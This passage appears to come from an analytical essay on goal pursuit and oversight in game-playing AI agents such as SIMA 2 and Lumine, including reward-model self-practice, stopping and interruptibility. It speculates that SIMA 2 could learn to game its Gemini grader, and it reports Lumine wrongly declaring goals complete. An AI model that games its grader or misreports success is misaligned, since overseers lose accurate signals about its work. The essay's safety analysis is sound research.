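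SIMA 2 kept between 80% and 92% of the original model's scores, similar to what Hancock and colleagues achieved with Gemma. The team calls the losses "modest" and, elsewhere, "minor". They are modest compared with those of OpenVLA, which scored zero on most of its tests. But losing almost a fifth of the science score is more than minor, and the team overstates the result when it writes that SIMA 2 acts "without sacrificing" its reasoning.

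The team's claim that RL caused no significant further loss is better supported. The average loss across the three tests was 15.3% before RL and 14.4% after it. Programming scores fell and mathematics scores recovered, which could be partly noise.

These tests also leave out abilities that matter for oversight, such as refusing harmful requests and admitting mistakes. An agent could become less likely to do either while keeping its knowledge of physics.

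### Practice without people

People suggested or demonstrated the tasks in SIMA 2's main training. In a further experiment, the SIMA Team replaced those people with two more Gemini models, a task setter and a reward model. The task setter looks at the game and proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably do from its current position. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, the reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

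The reward model scores the agent on a written rubric that covers whether it completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

#### Results in ASKA

The team first used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening a workshop's menu. SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

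This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same kind of reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. If the model overscores attempts that merely look complete, practice would raise the scores more than it improved the play. The rubric also penalizes wandering, so an experienced player who took a detour could lose points on a task that the player and the agent both completed.

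A second experiment provides a better check. The team turned on the task setter and told it to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as crafting and building. The setter received SIMA 2's results and could return to the agent's weak points, including ASKA's unusual crafting menu. People then gave the trained agent instructions in a new game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game itself determines whether a shelter exists, so at least some of the improvement was real.

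#### Results in generated worlds

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates an explorable world, image by image, from a description. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practice in generated cities, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where SIMA 2 had not practiced, such as walking to a red mushroom. The tasks were mainly navigation, so the results do not show whether the agent could learn to handle objects this way.

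DeepMind now has a better world generator. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes more advanced physics, sound and more natural human motion. A more accurate generator should make practice more useful, because an agent can learn to rely on errors in the generated world.

#### Voyager's loop, with training

Voyager also relied on a language model to propose its tasks and judge the results. In both systems, people write the overall goal as a sentence for the model that proposes tasks. Voyager stored each new skill as a program that a person could read or delete, whereas SIMA 2 stores it in the weights of the network that also plans and talks. To remove SIMA 2's skill of putting out campfires, engineers would have to retrain the network or go back to an earlier version.

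The loop also makes reward-seeking somewhat easier to imagine in SIMA 2 than in the robot policies. SIMA 2 and its grader are both versions of Gemini, so SIMA 2 may have much of the knowledge it would need to predict which attempts its grader will score highly. Nothing in the reported behavior suggests it uses this knowledge. The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether it does, because SIMA 2 reads text well enough to learn from documents about its grader.

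### Who sets the goal and who ends the work

Different people and models supply the parts of goal pursuit at different times.

| | Ordinary use | RL | Practice in ASKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the task | user | contractors, and successes found in recorded play | Gemini as task setter |
| Breaks it into steps | SIMA 2, or Gemini Pro | SIMA 2 | the task setter chooses a series of tasks, and SIMA 2 works out each one |
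| Judges success | SIMA 2 | a checking program | Gemini as reward model |
| Encourages stopping | habits from training | possibly the checking program | the rubric's penalty for unnecessary actions |

In ordinary use, the goal is still a sentence that the user can replace. The network now does most of the rest, including deciding when the task is complete. When SIMA 2 reached a campfire in ASKA, it wrote "I found a campfire" and treated the task as complete, and no separate model checked this. In the Gemini Robotics system, the ER model checks the scene after every command.

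SIMA 2 stops by outputting no actions, whereas SayCan selects a "done" option. SIMA 2 therefore has to keep choosing to do nothing until the user gives another instruction. It learned this mainly from the bridge data, where the SIMA Team deliberately included moments of inactivity after a completed task. Ordinary recordings would have taught it to keep acting, because a player who has chopped down a tree usually moves straight on to the next task. The team does not say whether the checking programs in RL limited the number of actions after success, as some of the tests did. If they did, reward also trained SIMA 2 to stop.

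All of this concerns stopping when a task is finished. Stopping when a user says so is a different ability, and it matters more for safety. In tests with several instructions in a row, the team gave each new instruction only after the agent had completed the previous task, so the tests do not show what happens if a user says "leave that tree alone" while SIMA 2 is chopping it down. The live instructions in the setter and solver recordings probably included some changes of mind, but the team cut most recordings into pieces with a single instruction each, which would have removed many of the moments when a player dropped one task for another.

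A simple test would be to interrupt SIMA 2 at different points in a task and count the actions it takes before it obeys. Comparing versions from before and after RL would show whether rewarding completion makes the agent slower to abandon a task.

### When Gemini Pro gives the instructions

The SIMA Team used Flash-Lite because a larger model would have been too slow to play a game in real time. To get better reasoning, the team also tried having Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. Every so often, Gemini Pro receives the recent video and its previous written summary, then writes an instruction for SIMA 2 and updates the summary. The summary serves as a longer memory than SIMA 2's own short history.

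The Gemini Robotics systems divide the work in the same way. In one example, the pair built a campfire by following a complicated diagram. In another, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", then said to go right, and the character went left. SIMA 2 alone can usually follow an instruction, but the team says its behavior depends mostly on the immediate task and less on what the user said earlier.

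That difference matters for rules that have to last. Suppose a user says at the start of a session that the agent must not take anything from other players' chests. With SIMA 2 alone, the rule could drop out of the short history before the agent finds a chest. With Gemini Pro in charge, the rule could stay in the summary, where a person can check for it and add it back if it is missing.

The team gives examples of this pairing but no success rates. This is unfortunate because, unlike the untrained baseline, the pair is a modular system with a good controller. Running it on the same tasks as SIMA 2 would have shown how much a separate planner adds. Hu and colleagues' robot tests suggest that a separate planner would help mostly on long tasks.

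### Lumine: long missions without reward

Lumine is built on a 7-billion-parameter VLM and was trained only by imitation. It was trained first on 1,731 hours of play with no instructions, then on 200 hours with instructions, and finally on 15 hours for which annotators had written down the player's likely thoughts. It processes five images per second and outputs key presses as text, in six short groups per image. It generates a thought only when something has changed or it needs a new goal.

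With this training, Lumine finished the first act of Genshin Impact's main story in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experienced ones. It completed the next two acts in 4.7 hours, although the 15 hours of written thoughts did not cover them. It also played the opening hours of two other games without further training. An agent evidently doesn't need rewards for success to pursue a goal for hours, at least in games that mark the next destination on the screen.

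#### A goal that the model rewrites

Lumine starts with a prompt to complete the main storyline mission. Its first thought replaces this instruction, and each later thought replaces the one before, so within moments the text that guides Lumine is text it wrote itself. It keeps only the latest thought and at most its last 20 images and actions, or four seconds of play.

The goal remains readable, unlike in OpenVLA. But the first reassurance was that people supply the text, and here they supply only the first version. An error in one thought can carry over into the next. *Lumine* reports mistakes in 8.8% of the 593 thoughts from the first act. A common one was premature completion, where the model wrote that it had achieved a goal when it had not. In a later mission, Lumine accidentally turned off the game's guidance to its next destination and failed to turn it back on. It confidently treated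 the attempt as a success, closed the menu and wandered around the map for about two hours.

The written thoughts seem to affect how Lumine plays. On five parts of the first act, with three attempts at each, it succeeded in 14 of 15 trials with thoughts and 10 of 15 without. Versions that saw only the current image succeeded in 8 with thoughts and 1 without. Without thoughts, enemies and puzzles often distracted the agent from the mission. However, the 15 hours of recordings with thoughts came from this same act, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on it.

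#### The wall in the way

Lumine also faced a natural version of the obstacle test that nobody had run on the ketchup-fetching robots. At one point a wall blocks the direct path to a golden marker, and the player has to turn aside and ride a current of air. Lumine often started the detour, gave up halfway and went back to the wall, because the marker still pointed that way. It usually got past such places eventually.

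This result is mixed under the definition of goal pursuit used here. Lumine does change its methods when it gets stuck, which a robot repeating a habit would not do. But it often follows the marker even when that keeps it from reaching the destination. The team attributes this to Lumine's four-second memory, which seems right, since an agent that has lost the record of why it turned away has no reason to keep going. Engineers also added a rule outside the network that makes Lumine write a new thought after 100 steps (20 seconds) without one, which helps it detect that it is stuck.

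### Where game agents are going

In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the latest version DeepMind had named. Other groups have used different training data. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model by imitation on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. They call it a vision-action model. It doesn't use language, so there is no text that an operator could edit.

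*AceAction-5M* (2026), a dataset published in November, instead adds more language. It labels recorded play with an overall task, the subgoals within it and the skill in use at each moment, and marks where one subgoal ends and the next begins. A model trained on these labels would learn to break down tasks and recognize when each part is finished. SayCan relied on its prompt and scoring rule for both. If the model also wrote out its subgoals as it played, people could compare them with its actions.

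DeepMind's next step is EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one world. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, want agents to plan over weeks or months, remember what happened and keep learning new skills. SIMA 2's memory is too short for this. An agent that does this will need to store its goals between sessions, either in notes people can read or in weights that keep changing. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, away from live players.
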